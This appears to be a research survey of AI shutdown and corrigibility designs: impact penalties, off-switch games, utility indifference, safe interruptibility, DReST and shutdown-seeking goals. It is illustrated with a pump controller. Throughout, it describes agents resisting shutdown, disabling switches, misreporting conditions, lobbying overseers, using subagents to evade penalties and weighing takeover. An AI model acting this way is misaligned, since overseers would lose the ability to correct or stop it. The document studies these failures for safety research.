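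These penalties count gains in an agent's abilities as well as losses because designers also need to be able to correct the agent. An agent that hides from the people who want to switch it off has lost no ability, but compared with being off, it has gained the ability to pursue almost any goal. The counting argument for self-preservation relies on the same fact, that staying on helps with most goals. Here it means that avoiding shutdown raises the attainable value of most auxiliary rewards and so incurs a large penalty.

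### Five small tests

Turner and colleagues tried AUP in five gridworlds. The agent had to reach a goal without

- pushing a crate into a corner,
- bumping into a person who was walking up and down,
- disabling an off switch, or
- stopping a pallet on its way to a person.

In the fifth world, the agent had to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt without putting it back on the belt. In the off-switch world, the agent was shut down after two steps unless it disabled the switch, so the best result was for it to leave the switch alone and never reach the goal.

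The researchers also removed parts of AUP one at a time to find out which ones mattered.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, looking one step ahead | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
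| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, counting only losses | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

Agents penalized with relative reachability, or with the version of attainable utility preservation (AUP) that counted only losses, disabled the off switch because avoiding shutdown doesn't reduce any of the abilities those penalties measure. The agent whose AUP penalty used the starting state as its baseline also disabled the switch, and it acted to stop the pallet, which the agent with no penalty had let through.

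Full AUP uses the stepwise baseline, counts gains and losses, and looks several steps ahead. These choices matter more than whether the penalty is based on reachable states or random rewards. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used the same baseline and counted gains.

The tests are a very small-scale demonstration. The full AUP agent had a perfect model of its world and planned nine steps ahead. It could also leave the switch alone by doing nothing, which AUP never penalizes.

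### Disabling the switch one step later

The version of AUP that looked only one step ahead failed the off-switch test. Turner and colleagues explain why with an example in which the only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step the agent is on. The agent is switched off unless it disables the switch at the first or second step. If it disables the switch now, it can stay on forever, which is worth 1/(1 − γ). If it does nothing now, it can still disable the switch at the next step. Turner and colleagues value this at γ/(1 − γ), so the penalty for disabling the switch now is only 1. At γ = 0.99, the two values are 100 and 99.

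The figure for doing nothing leaves out the current step's reward, even though the agent is still on. Under the paper's definition of the auxiliary reward, doing nothing is also worth 100, so the penalty is 0. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) repeats the original figures. The conclusion is the same whether or not we count the current step's reward, because a comparison with actually being off would give a penalty of 100.

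The one-step comparison goes wrong because it scores doing nothing by the best plan that could follow, which includes disabling the switch. Turner and colleagues solve this by comparing what happens if the agent does nothing for several steps. By then the agent will have been shut down unless it disabled the switch, so the penalty for disabling it is large. This requires a model that predicts the shutdown. An agent that doesn't know that the farmer comes every morning can't include his visit in the comparison.

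Designers could also calculate the auxiliary values for an agent that must still keep its impact low at later steps. Disabling the switch one step later would no longer count as an available plan, though the calculation would take more computing power.

### An agent that never finishes

In the four worlds without a vase, reaching the goal ends the episode. The agent can't earn any auxiliary reward after that, so every Qᵢ for the final step is 0. The penalty for finishing is therefore the total the agent could have earned after doing nothing, which is the same as the scale. Dividing one by the other gives 1, and since the task reward for reaching the goal is also 1, the agent receives

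1 − λ

for finishing. At the researchers' usual setting of λ = 0.67, this is 0.33, so finishing is worthwhile. At λ = 1.5 it is −0.5. With any λ above 1, the agent never enters the goal square, whichever auxiliary rewards the designer chose.

A side-effect penalty can keep a pump controller running even if it has no reward for survival and gets a reward of 1 for drying the field and switching itself off. With a penalty weight of λ = 1.5, the controller would do better to leave the job slightly unfinished and stay on, because the penalty counts the loss of its own abilities as damage.

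Turner and colleagues suggest that designers start with a high λ, the weight on the side-effect penalty, and lower it until the agent does its job. This is a sensible way to avoid damage, since an agent with a high λ does very little. But if finishing the job means switching off, the farmer's first controller will never finish, and the farmer will have to recognise that the penalty is the cause.

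### Which side of the comparison shutdown is on

An impact penalty can restrain self-preservation or create it. Suppose the pump controller's only auxiliary reward is 1 for each hour it is on, so at γ = 0.99 its attainable value is 100 while it runs and 0 once it is off. If the farmer is about to switch it off, doing nothing leads to a value of 0 and disabling the switch leads to 100, so disabling the switch incurs an unscaled penalty of 100. If the field is dry and nobody is coming, doing nothing leads to 100 and switching itself off leads to 0, so switching itself off incurs the same penalty.

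Giving the off state a different value doesn't solve this. If being off counted as 60, both penalties would be 40. If it counted as 100, the controller could switch itself off without a penalty, but it could also disable the farmer's switch without one.

The farmer could make shutdown the default by adding a timer that switches the controller off every evening unless he renews it. Doing nothing then leads to shutdown whether or not the field is dry, and the penalty falls only on attempts to stay on. The drawback is that if he forgets to renew the timer during a flood, the controller will let it run out then too.

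| Penalty | The farmer is about to switch the controller off | The field is dry and the controller should switch itself off |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise baseline with lookahead, gains and losses | Discourages disabling the switch | Discourages switching off |
| Stepwise baseline with lookahead, losses only | Does not discourage disabling the switch | Discourages switching off |
| Starting-state baseline, gains and losses | Can work either way | Discourages switching off |

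The starting-state baseline can either encourage or discourage breaking the switch, because the controller began with its power on and its switch intact. Being off and having a broken switch are both changes from that state, and the auxiliary rewards determine which is penalized more.

Experiments with the starting-state baseline also gave conflicting results. In Turner and colleagues' test, the agent with this baseline disabled the switch. When Krakovna and colleagues ran the same kind of test, agents left the switch alone under every penalty that used this baseline. The researchers suggest this is probably because disabling the switch is irreversible. The penalty's weight may explain the difference. Krakovna and colleagues tuned it for each test and tried values up to 300. Turner and colleagues used a weight (λ) of 0.67, and their starting-state agent also left the switch alone when λ was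 above 1.

The two groups agree about measures that count only losses. With an inaction baseline, Krakovna and colleagues' agents disabled the switch if the measure counted only losses of reachability or attainable utility, and left it alone if the measure also counted gains. They warn that counting gains can also discourage changes that people want. They note that this result does not hold in the *AI Safety Gridworlds* environment where an interruption holds the agent in place without ending the episode. A penalty that works for one kind of shutdown may therefore fail for another.

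The penalty also doesn't depend on the reason for the shutdown. If weeds are about to clog the intake and stall the pumps, clearing them keeps the controller running, whereas doing nothing would let it stop. Clearing the weeds is therefore penalized as heavily as locking the farmer out. People would want the controller to prevent a shutdown caused by weeds and accept one ordered by the farmer, but to do so it needs information about which shutdown comes from someone with the authority to stop it.

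Turner's 2022 thesis describes side-effect avoidance as a game in which a person waits before telling an AI its objective. Until then, the AI does best by staying able to perform well on any objective it might plausibly receive, which is why it should avoid breaking things. But if the AI can do nothing once it is off, it also has a reason to stay on until it learns its objective, unless being off would serve enough of the objectives it considers plausible.

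### Larger worlds

The gridworlds have only dozens of states. Wainwright and Eckersley's *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much harder test, based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. An agent moves around this grid and earns rewards for tasks such as building or removing patterns. It also gets a score for any unnecessary side effects it causes. The agent can upset a changing pattern just by walking up to it, because no cell next to the agent can come to life or die.

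*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife with a single auxiliary reward. An agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number. That number became the auxiliary reward, so nobody had to decide which patterns were worth protecting. The task reward did not depend on the green patterns, and the researchers measured side effects by comparing those patterns at the end of an episode with how they would have looked without the agent.

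They compared AUP with an agent trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | AUP's reward compared with no penalty | AUP's side effects compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy version | Higher | 28% |
| Remove patterns | About the same | About 75% |
| Build patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while new cells keep appearing | 111% | 39% |

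AUP reduced side effects in all four tasks, though by widely varying amounts, and lowered the reward in only one. A simpler penalty on any difference from the starting state reduced side effects more than AUP did in some of the static tasks. When new cells kept appearing, the agent with that penalty wandered and usually earned no reward.

The results were sensitive to the penalty's weight. In a separate set of runs on the easy building task, the agent without a penalty earned 31.4 and had a side-effect score of 4.25.

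| Final λ | Reward | Side-effect score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30.9 | 2.19 |
| 0.5 | 12.1 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

At the highest setting, the agent stopped moving. Using more auxiliary rewards didn't reliably help either. With eight instead of one, the reward fell to 0.2, which surprised the researchers because adding auxiliary rewards had reduced side effects in the gridworlds without harming performance.

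The SafeLife experiments show that AUP can work in a world with too many states to list, but they did not include an off switch. They also used the one-step comparison, which had failed the off-switch test in the gridworlds. The version that passed has to predict several steps ahead, which is much harder in SafeLife, where small disturbances can spread unpredictably. Turner writes in his thesis that he has no approach that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power.

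### Getting round the penalty with a second machine

AUP measures only what the agent itself can do. In 2020 the researcher Stuart Armstrong described how an agent could exploit this by building another agent.

Suppose the pump controller sets up a second controller with the same task reward and no penalty. If the second controller obeyed the first, the first could use it to pursue its auxiliary rewards, so the first controller's attainable values would rise and it would incur a large penalty. A second controller that didn't obey the first might hardly change those values. It could also help or obstruct the first controller just enough to keep those values where they would have been anyway. The second controller could then change the field by any amount without adding to the first controller's penalty.

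When the farmer comes, the first controller lets him switch it off, as AUP intends, but the second keeps running, so he still can't stop the pumping. The first controller has nevertheless behaved perfectly according to the impact measure.

No agent in the gridworlds could build another agent, so the tests could not reveal this problem. It matters more for language-model agents that can start copies of themselves. Designers could extend the penalty to what the copies can do, but they would first need a rule for deciding which machines count as part of the agent.

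### Penalties that adjust themselves

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted AUP for language models. It's impractical to calculate auxiliary Q-values for a model that writes software, and AUP offers no principled way to choose λ. Their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, replaces the auxiliary rewards with scores from a group of overseers, which can be smaller language models. It replaces doing nothing with a designated safe action, a₀. If overseer i gives action a the score qᵢ(a), the penalty is

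Δ(a) = Σ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|.

The system picks the action with the highest U(a) − λΔ(a), where U is the main agent's own rating of the action. After each decision it finds out how bad the outcome was, on a scale ℓ from 0 to 1, and updates the weight:

new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α).

Here α is the rate of bad outcomes the designer will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With η = 0.3 and α = 0.05, a bad outcome raises λ by 0.285 and a good one lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 good outcomes to cancel one bad one, which corresponds to the tolerated rate of one in 20.

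Overman and Bayati prove that after T decisions the average loss is at most

α + ((L − λ₀)/η + 1)/T,

where λ₀ is the starting weight and L is a weight high enough to make the system always choose the safe action. For example, if L = 3 and λ₀ = 0, the bound after 300 decisions is about 8.7%, and it approaches 5% as the number grows. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the situations. It does require that the safe action never causes a loss, that the system learns the outcome of each decision, and that the overseers' scores distinguish every other action from the safe one.

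One test of the method used 300 real software problems. A coding agent produced three solutions to each, and in about half the cases it had a secret instruction to make the most thorough one harmful. Ten weaker models reviewed the solutions without knowing what to look for. The least thorough solution, which was never harmful, served as the safe action. In a second test, a model played a text adventure game in which players can gain by behaving unethically.

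| Setting | Harmful code accepted | Software problems solved | Ethical violations in the game | Game reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the safe action | 0% | 12.0% | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 14.0% | 16.7% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The rates of harm stayed close to their targets in both tests. In the game, the 15% target reduced violations by about two fifths without lowering the reward.

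The calibrated method gained little on the software problems. If we ignored the overseers and picked at random, taking the most thorough solution in 5/55 of cases and the least thorough in the rest, we would expect to accept harmful code 5% of the time and solve about 13.5% of the problems, compared with 14.3% for the calibrated method. Most of the safety came from using the safe action often, and the overseers' judgement added little. The method's advantage is that nobody has to know the right fraction in advance. When the share of harmful solutions rose suddenly from 20% to 80%, the method stayed within about two percentage points of its target, while a majority vote with an adjustable threshold went well above it.

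Neither test involved an agent's own shutdown. A farmer using the method could make accepting shutdown the safe action whenever he reaches for the switch, which would avoid some of the trouble with baselines. He could also make switching off the safe action once the field is dry, so that finishing the job no longer carried a penalty. The overseers would still have to detect when the controller did something other than the safe action. If they all gave a disabled switch the same score as a working one, Δ would be 0 and no value of λ would help.

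A limit on the average rate of harm is also poorly suited to protecting off switches. Overman and Bayati say their method is less suitable for very rare catastrophes. At a target of 5%, it could allow five bad outcomes in a hundred decisions, and a controller needs to disable its switch only once. The method corrects itself by raising λ after something goes wrong, so it also depends on the controller not interfering with that mechanism.

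## Designs meant to make an agent accept shutdown

An impact penalty discourages the pump controller equally strongly from both locking the farmer out and clearing weeds that are about to stall it. Other designs build acceptance of shutdown into the agent's goals, beliefs or training, but many of them deal only with the off switch. A controller that leaves its switch alone might still hoard fuel, or report that a dry field is wet so that the farmer never comes to switch it off. We therefore also have to ask how each design affects the agent's motive for changing its surroundings.

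### An agent that is unsure what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that gains from keeping its off switch. The robot's goal is to do what is best for a person, but it isn't sure what that is. It has an action in mind and can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. Being off has a value of 0.

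Suppose the pump controller estimates that running at full power overnight is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, perhaps because the current might wash away newly sown seed. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the farmer knows about the seed and the controller waits for him, he allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The controller gains 4 by deferring because the farmer's decision reflects information the controller lacks.

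Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person chooses rationally, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

This reasoning depends on what causes the shutdown. If lightning had an even chance of stopping the controller while it waited, waiting would be worth only 2, so the controller would have a reason to protect itself from lightning. The same applies to weeds. Unlike an impact penalty, this design therefore distinguishes such hazards from the farmer's decision to shut the controller down. It also gives the controller a reason to keep the farmer well informed, since a misled farmer's decision is no more useful to it than a lightning strike. In the ideal case, the design removes the motives to deceive him and to disable the switch.

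A survival reward can bring both motives back. Suppose the controller receives a reward B for remaining on. It is certain to collect B if it acts at once, but has only an 80% chance if it waits. Acting is worth 4 + B and waiting is worth 8 + 0.8B, so the controller stops deferring once B exceeds 20. This threshold equals the size of the possible harm, whatever its probability, because the controller loses B in exactly the cases where the farmer saves it from losing 20. With the original hourly reward and γ = 0.99, staying on is worth 100, so the controller would bypass the farmer unless the possible harm exceeded 100.

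Rewards for other work can have the same effect. If the controller expects to earn 30 from jobs later in the season and can't do them once it is off, B is 30. The farmer can avoid this only if he considers those jobs too when he decides whether to switch it off.

He also has to be a good judge. If he makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 8 − 12e, so waiting is better than acting only if he is wrong less than a third of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a trade-off between the agent's confidence in its own decision and its confidence in the person's. The agent may reason better and faster, but it knows less about what the person wants.

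Designers can't simply make the agent as uncertain as possible, because an agent with no idea what people want can't tell which action to propose. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' calculations, the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Extra uncertainty makes it defer to people more but achieve less, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from.

They also point out that their robot can learn about the person's wishes only from the switch. If the controller could find out about the seed with a camera, it could disable the switch, look, and then decide. That would be worth 8, the same as asking a farmer who never makes mistakes. Asking a farmer who is wrong 10% of the time is worth only 6.8, so the controller would do better to disable the switch and use the camera.

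### When the agent's model is wrong

People most need an off switch when the designers have made a mistake, but such a mistake can also remove the agent's reason to defer. Suppose the controller's starting beliefs give zero probability to washing away the seed. It expects 10 from running at full power. If it thinks the farmer makes a mistake 1% of the time, it expects only 9.9 from waiting, so it goes ahead. No evidence can raise a probability of zero, so if the farmer orders it to stop, the controller will conclude that the order is a mistake.

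*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) works through a similar case with a programming error. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the approach behind the off-switch game.) A safe action is worth 1 to the person. A risky one is worth 2 or −50 with equal probability, and only the person knows which. In one system out of ten, a sign error makes the system value the bad outcome at +54. This system takes the risky action whatever the person says, so the person loses 50 in 5% of all cases. Averaged over all cases, that is a loss of 2.5, which the other cases can't offset because none is worth more than 2.

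Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, since the faulty system has no reason to obey it. If engineers instead add a mechanism that overrides the system's choice, the person can get 0.9 on average by ordering the safe action and shutting down any system that does something else. But the faulty system takes the override into account when it chooses its actions. It will avoid the situation in which the override works if it can reach its goal another way, and the person's average then becomes negative again.

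Testing the agent first may not reveal the error. Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed that an agent should obey for a trial period, then act independently only if its model predicted the person's orders well. Carey describes an agent whose model represents a good action and a bad one as the same action. The agent predicts every order perfectly during the trial, then always performs the bad action.

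Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong. The agent must have no incentive to remove or avoid the module, and it should preferably have a small incentive to keep it.

### Paying the agent exactly what it loses

One way to remove that incentive is to reward the agent for being shut down. If the pump controller expects a reward of 100 from staying on, a fixed bonus above 100 makes it switch off at once, and a bonus below 100 means it never will. Utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010, instead gives the controller exactly what it expected from staying on whenever the farmer switches it off. If that expectation falls to 60, so does the shutdown reward. The controller then has no reason to prevent the farmer from using the switch or to provoke him into using it.

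In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues studied this idea in a paper called *Corrigibility*. They wanted an agent to

- shut down when someone presses its button,
- not prevent anyone from pressing the button,
- not cause anyone to press it,
- build other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too, and
- otherwise do its normal job.

Utility indifference doesn't give an agent a reason to keep its switch working. Suppose the wire to the controller's switch is corroding and the repair takes an hour. The controller would lose an hour's reward and gain nothing, because it expects the same total reward whether or not the farmer can switch it off. It also has no reason to give a second controller a working switch. Carey adds that an agent might find another use for the parts of its switch. If the compensation covers only what the agent expects once it reaches the switch, the agent will avoid the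 switch for even a slight benefit.

Compensation can also increase an agent's motive to change its surroundings. In the earlier storm example, securing the fuel became about five times as valuable once the controller had stopped the farmer's visits. Full compensation has the same effect, because the controller plans as if the farmer will never switch it off. It therefore has more reason to take the fuel he needs for his tractor, even though it has no reason to keep him from the switch.

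*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) builds on this approach with a safety layer for agents that may also try to influence people. In its example, an agent runs a factory that makes ten cars per time step. The agent earns 2 for each petrol car made before people press a button to stop petrol production, and −2 for each one made after. An electric car always earns 1. Without lobbying, people press the button after six steps, but the agent can give up one car per step to lobby them.

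In Holtman's simulations, an agent with any lobbying power used it to delay the button press. If each lobbying action delayed the press by more than one step, people never pressed the button. The agent had no incentive to lobby when an electric car earned exactly 2 after the press, since ten cars then earned 20 per step both before and after it. At 1.5 the agent lobbied for a later press, and at 2.5 for an earlier one.

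Designers would have to set this value before starting the agent, because if people chose it when they pressed the button, the agent could lobby them about that too. Holtman's layer uses Armstrong's approach of making the agent calculate the balance itself when the button is pressed. Holtman proves that the layer works in a large class of simulated worlds and that his agents meet all five of Soares and colleagues' criteria. The agents also have an incentive to protect the important parts of the layer, which simple indifference doesn't provide. But he excludes hostile worlds, where other forces may be strong enough to break the layer. He also later found a case in which an agent meets all the criteria and is still less corrigible than people would like.

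The layer removes the agent's motive to lobby about the button, but the agent keeps its normal goal until someone presses the button. If advertising petrol cars raised the factory's reward for reasons unrelated to the button, the agent would still advertise them.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all five criteria across a broad class of environments if the agent maximises its expected total reward. This may not contradict Holtman, whose agent adjusts its reward using its own expectations. The paper proposes separate scores in a strict order of priority. The safety scores rule out actions first, and the task reward decides only among the actions that remain. In the off-switch example, no value of B could then justify bypassing the farmer. But the safety scores would have to cover every way of bypassing him, including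 false reports about the field.

### Learning as if nobody had interfered

In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proposed safe interruptibility, which controls what an agent learns when people stop it during training. Suppose the controller can use a pump near the farmhouse. This leads to a situation worth 10 if the controller then acts well, but half the time the farmer interrupts and makes it stand idle, which is worth 0. A distant pump reliably leads to a situation worth 6.

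Two standard algorithms treat the interruptions differently. Q-learning values a choice by the best action that could follow it, so it gives the nearby pump a value of 10 whether or not the farmer steps in. SARSA uses the action that actually follows, so it gives that pump an average value of 5 and learns to prefer the distant one. A modified version of SARSA avoids this preference. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) classes Q-learning's behaviour as a kind of ignorance, because Q-learning calculates values as if the agent will always act optimally, leaving out the chance that someone will change what the agent does.

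Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, note that safe interruptibility doesn't work with policy gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly. A2C, the algorithm that learned to disable interruptions in the gridworld test, is one of these methods. Even with a suitable algorithm, safe interruptibility guarantees only that training never rewards the agent for avoiding interruptions. The agent could still generalise badly and resist shutdown later.

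If the farmer's switch ends the episode instead of making the controller stand idle, the standard form of Q-learning counts any reward after the switch as 0, so it can still learn to avoid the farmer. It can also learn to prevent shutdowns caused by storms and fuel shortages, because these don't come from an operator and Q-learning treats them as part of the environment.

### No preference between long and short runs

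Thornley (2024) proves in *The shutdown problem* that, under fairly ordinary conditions, an agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent people from pressing it, and one that prefers it pressed will try to get them to press it. Agents that distinguish between outcomes well enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. The more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to influence whether the button is pressed later.

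These results assume that the agent can compare any two outcomes. Thornley therefore proposes an agent that has preferences only between runs of the same length. It prefers a 100-hour run with a dry field to a 100-hour run with a wet one, but has no preference between a 100-hour run and a 1,000-hour run. Here, an agent prefers one of two options if it always picks that option, and has no preference if it picks between them at random.

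Suppose the farmer might switch the controller off after 100 hours or after 1,000, and disabling the switch would take an hour of pumping time. Disabling it would make both runs slightly worse, leaving 99 hours of pumping in the shorter run and 999 in the longer one. It would also make the longer run more likely, but this doesn't count as a benefit, so the controller leaves the switch alone.

The same reasoning applies to building an earth bank against storms, getting extra fuel, and flooding the field to keep the farmer away. If the controller has to give something up to make a change, and the only benefit is a longer run, it won't make the change. The design therefore removes much of the controller's motive to alter its surroundings, including in some ways the farmer would want. But if the controller could disable the switch without giving anything up, or if doing so saved a little electricity,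 this argument would give no reason to expect it to leave the switch alone.

Thornley and colleagues train agents for this with a reward called DReST. An agent goes through the same small world many times, and its reward each time is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here c is the value of the coins the agent collects in a run, and m is the most it could have collected in a run of that length. N is the number of times it has already chosen that length, i is the number of the current run, k is the number of possible lengths, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that has just made three long runs gets 0.85 times c/m for a fourth long run and 1.17 times c/m for a short one. The agent can't tell which run it is in, so it can't deliberately alternate. Its best policy is to choose between the lengths with equal probability and then collect as much as it can in each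 run.

In the main example, a run lasts four steps unless the agent presses a button that adds four more. The best coin within reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. The agents learned to choose between the lengths at random and to collect the best coin available in each. They took only a little longer to learn to collect coins well than agents trained with an ordinary reward.

An agent trained to choose at random between run lengths won't necessarily choose at random whether to resist shutdown once deployed. Thornley and colleagues argue that a deployed agent rarely chooses a run length directly. Its actions only change the probabilities of different lengths, and it won't sacrifice anything to change them.

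In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the training to larger neural networks and to two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then tested the language models in a new setting, where a model could give something up to influence when it was shut down.

| Measure | Qwen, without DReST | Qwen, with DReST | Llama, without DReST | Llama, with DReST |
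|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where paying was the most likely choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

The effect carried over to a situation that was not in the models' training. The near-complete success in the second row is for a model that always takes its most likely option. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the first row matters too. An agent with no preference about run length should have a probability of 0 there. If a model had ten independent chances to interfere and took each with probability 0.30, it would interfere at least once 97% of the time. Tests of such models on longer and more varied work would be more informative. *ShutdownMod* (2026) proposes a way to turn any record of an agent's actions into a shutdown test.

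Thorstad objects that the design makes agents much less useful than the experiments suggest. Suppose the best coin in a long run is worth 100 instead of 3. An ordinary agent always presses the button and collects 100, while a DReST agent presses it half the time and collects 51 on average. Both get a perfect score for usefulness, because Thornley and colleagues compare each run only with other runs of the same length. Cullen and colleagues' larger DReST agents scored 11% and 18% higher on usefulness than ordinary agents, but this doesn't mean they collected more coins. The researchers know about this gap, but Thornley and colleagues chose the measure because an agent that always takes the longer run to get more coins has the preference they are trying to avoid.

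Thorstad also doubts that an agent needs to be neutral about run length. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it but drops it when asked. An agent might likewise prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop, then stop because it respects the request or takes it as a sign of danger. This would preserve the agent's usefulness if training can reliably produce that respect. But an agent that respects requests could still try to avoid receiving them. A controller that always obeys the farmer could keep the field damp so that he never asks it to stop.

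### Shutdown as the goal

Goldstein and Robinson, in *Shutdown-Seeking AI*, propose giving an AI the single final goal of being shut down. Such an agent would normally switch itself off at once, as agents with only negative rewards do. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an agent like this as fairly safe but not very useful. Goldstein and Robinson therefore suggest putting an obstacle in its way, such as locking the shutdown button in a safe and offering the AI access in exchange for completing a task.

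The obstacle also works as a tripwire. If the AI learns to hack before finishing its task, it can open the safe and shut down, so it doesn't need to use the skill against people. Goldstein and Robinson argue that shutdown is easier to define than human welfare. They add that an AI with a goal such as making a thousand paperclips may keep using resources to check its work, because it can never be completely sure that it has succeeded, whereas an AI that has shut down can't continue checking.

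Soares and colleagues worried that such an agent would manipulate people into shutting it down. Suppose the farmer promises to switch the controller off when the field is dry, which takes 200 hours. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 per hour, a reward after 200 hours is worth 0.13 of its full value. If flooding the neighbour's house would make the farmer switch the controller off within two hours, the reward would be worth 0.98. The controller would then have a strong incentive to damage its surroundings, although it would never disable the switch.

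Goldstein and Robinson reply that if the AI gets people to shut it down, the only result is a shutdown, and people can start again with another AI. They suggest using shutdown-seeking AIs to test a development process before building systems with other goals. Their reply works if the AI only persuades people with words, but if a controller floods a neighbour's house to get itself switched off, the damage remains. Thornley and colleagues also warn that such an AI might do serious harm to ensure nobody can ever turn it back on. Goldstein and Robinson think it would usually find a straightforward shutdown more reliable, since people might stop it if it first tried to disempower them. If it expects only a temporary shutdown, though, it might set up defences for the time it is off.

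Training could also produce the wrong goal. An AI that gets a reward for pressing a shutdown button may come to value pressing the button rather than being off. It would then have a reason to disconnect the button and keep pressing it.

### Goals that an agent can satisfy

Some researchers suggest giving agents several bounded goals, each with a target that the agent can overshoot as well as miss. As in homeostatic reinforcement learning, the agent loses reward as it moves away from its targets. The pump controller's score might be

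−(m − 30)² − (f − 60)²,

where m is the soil moisture and f is the fuel in the tank, both in percent. Lowering the moisture from 40 to 39 gains 19 points, but lowering it from 31 to 30 gains only 1, and drying the soil further loses points. Because the deviations are squared, the controller works on whichever target it has missed by most, and it can rest when it has met both. It also loses points if it fills the tank above 60%.

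Bounded goals reduce the benefit of extreme measures, but they don't make the agent indifferent to shutdown. If the farmer switches the controller off in a wet month and the moisture rises to 40, the score falls by 100. The controller still has a reason to prevent the shutdown, unless doing so would move it further from another target, such as one for the farmer's access to the switch. It might also build a second controller without these limits. Supporters answer that a well-designed agent would count the second controller's side effects against its own targets, which requires the designers to have included the right targets.

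Designers could also set a time limit by making an agent prefer shutdown after a fixed period. Thornley and colleagues think this would help but doubt that any period is both long enough for useful work and short enough to be safe.

Whatever goals its designers choose, training may give an AI preferences they didn't intend, such as wanting a high score or wanting to go on existing. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes that developers satisfy such preferences when this costs little, as long as they don't catch the AI undermining their control. If an AI wants to go on existing, for example, they could promise to store its weights permanently. The paper compares these preferences with hunger, which is compatible with being a good person but can lead people to steal if they have no other way to eat.

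Developers would look for a payment that the AI values as much as a 99% chance of getting the cheap thing it wants most. An AI with only cheap preferences should then cooperate unless it thinks its chance of a successful takeover is greater than 0.99 times its confidence that the developers will pay. An AI that is 90% sure of being paid would need more than an 89% chance of success to prefer a takeover, while one that is 50% sure would need only about 50%. The proposal therefore depends heavily on whether the AI trusts its developers.

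An AI's desire to continue existing is harder to test than its desire for a high score. Developers can give different scores on different tasks and see how the AI responds, but they can't honestly offer to store its weights in one trial and delete them in another, because they will only do one or the other. They would therefore have to rely on what the AI says. In a small trial for the post, Claude Opus 4.6 denied having a lasting desire for continued existence, but one conversation can't show whether this was accurate.

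Redwood Research also acknowledges that paid AIs might work less hard, and that satisfying an AI's modest preferences could leave its behavior driven by more ambitious ones. An AI that wants its weights to do important work at the company is hard to satisfy, because stored weights do no work, so it would still have a reason to obstruct its replacement.

The farmer could give the pump controller its hourly reward whether or not it is running. Unlike utility indifference, this would compensate the controller for shutdowns caused by storms and empty tanks as well as by the switch. The hourly reward would then no longer give it a reason to hoard fuel or keep the field wet. But the engineer would still need a separate reward for draining the field, and that reward could give the controller a new reason to stay on.
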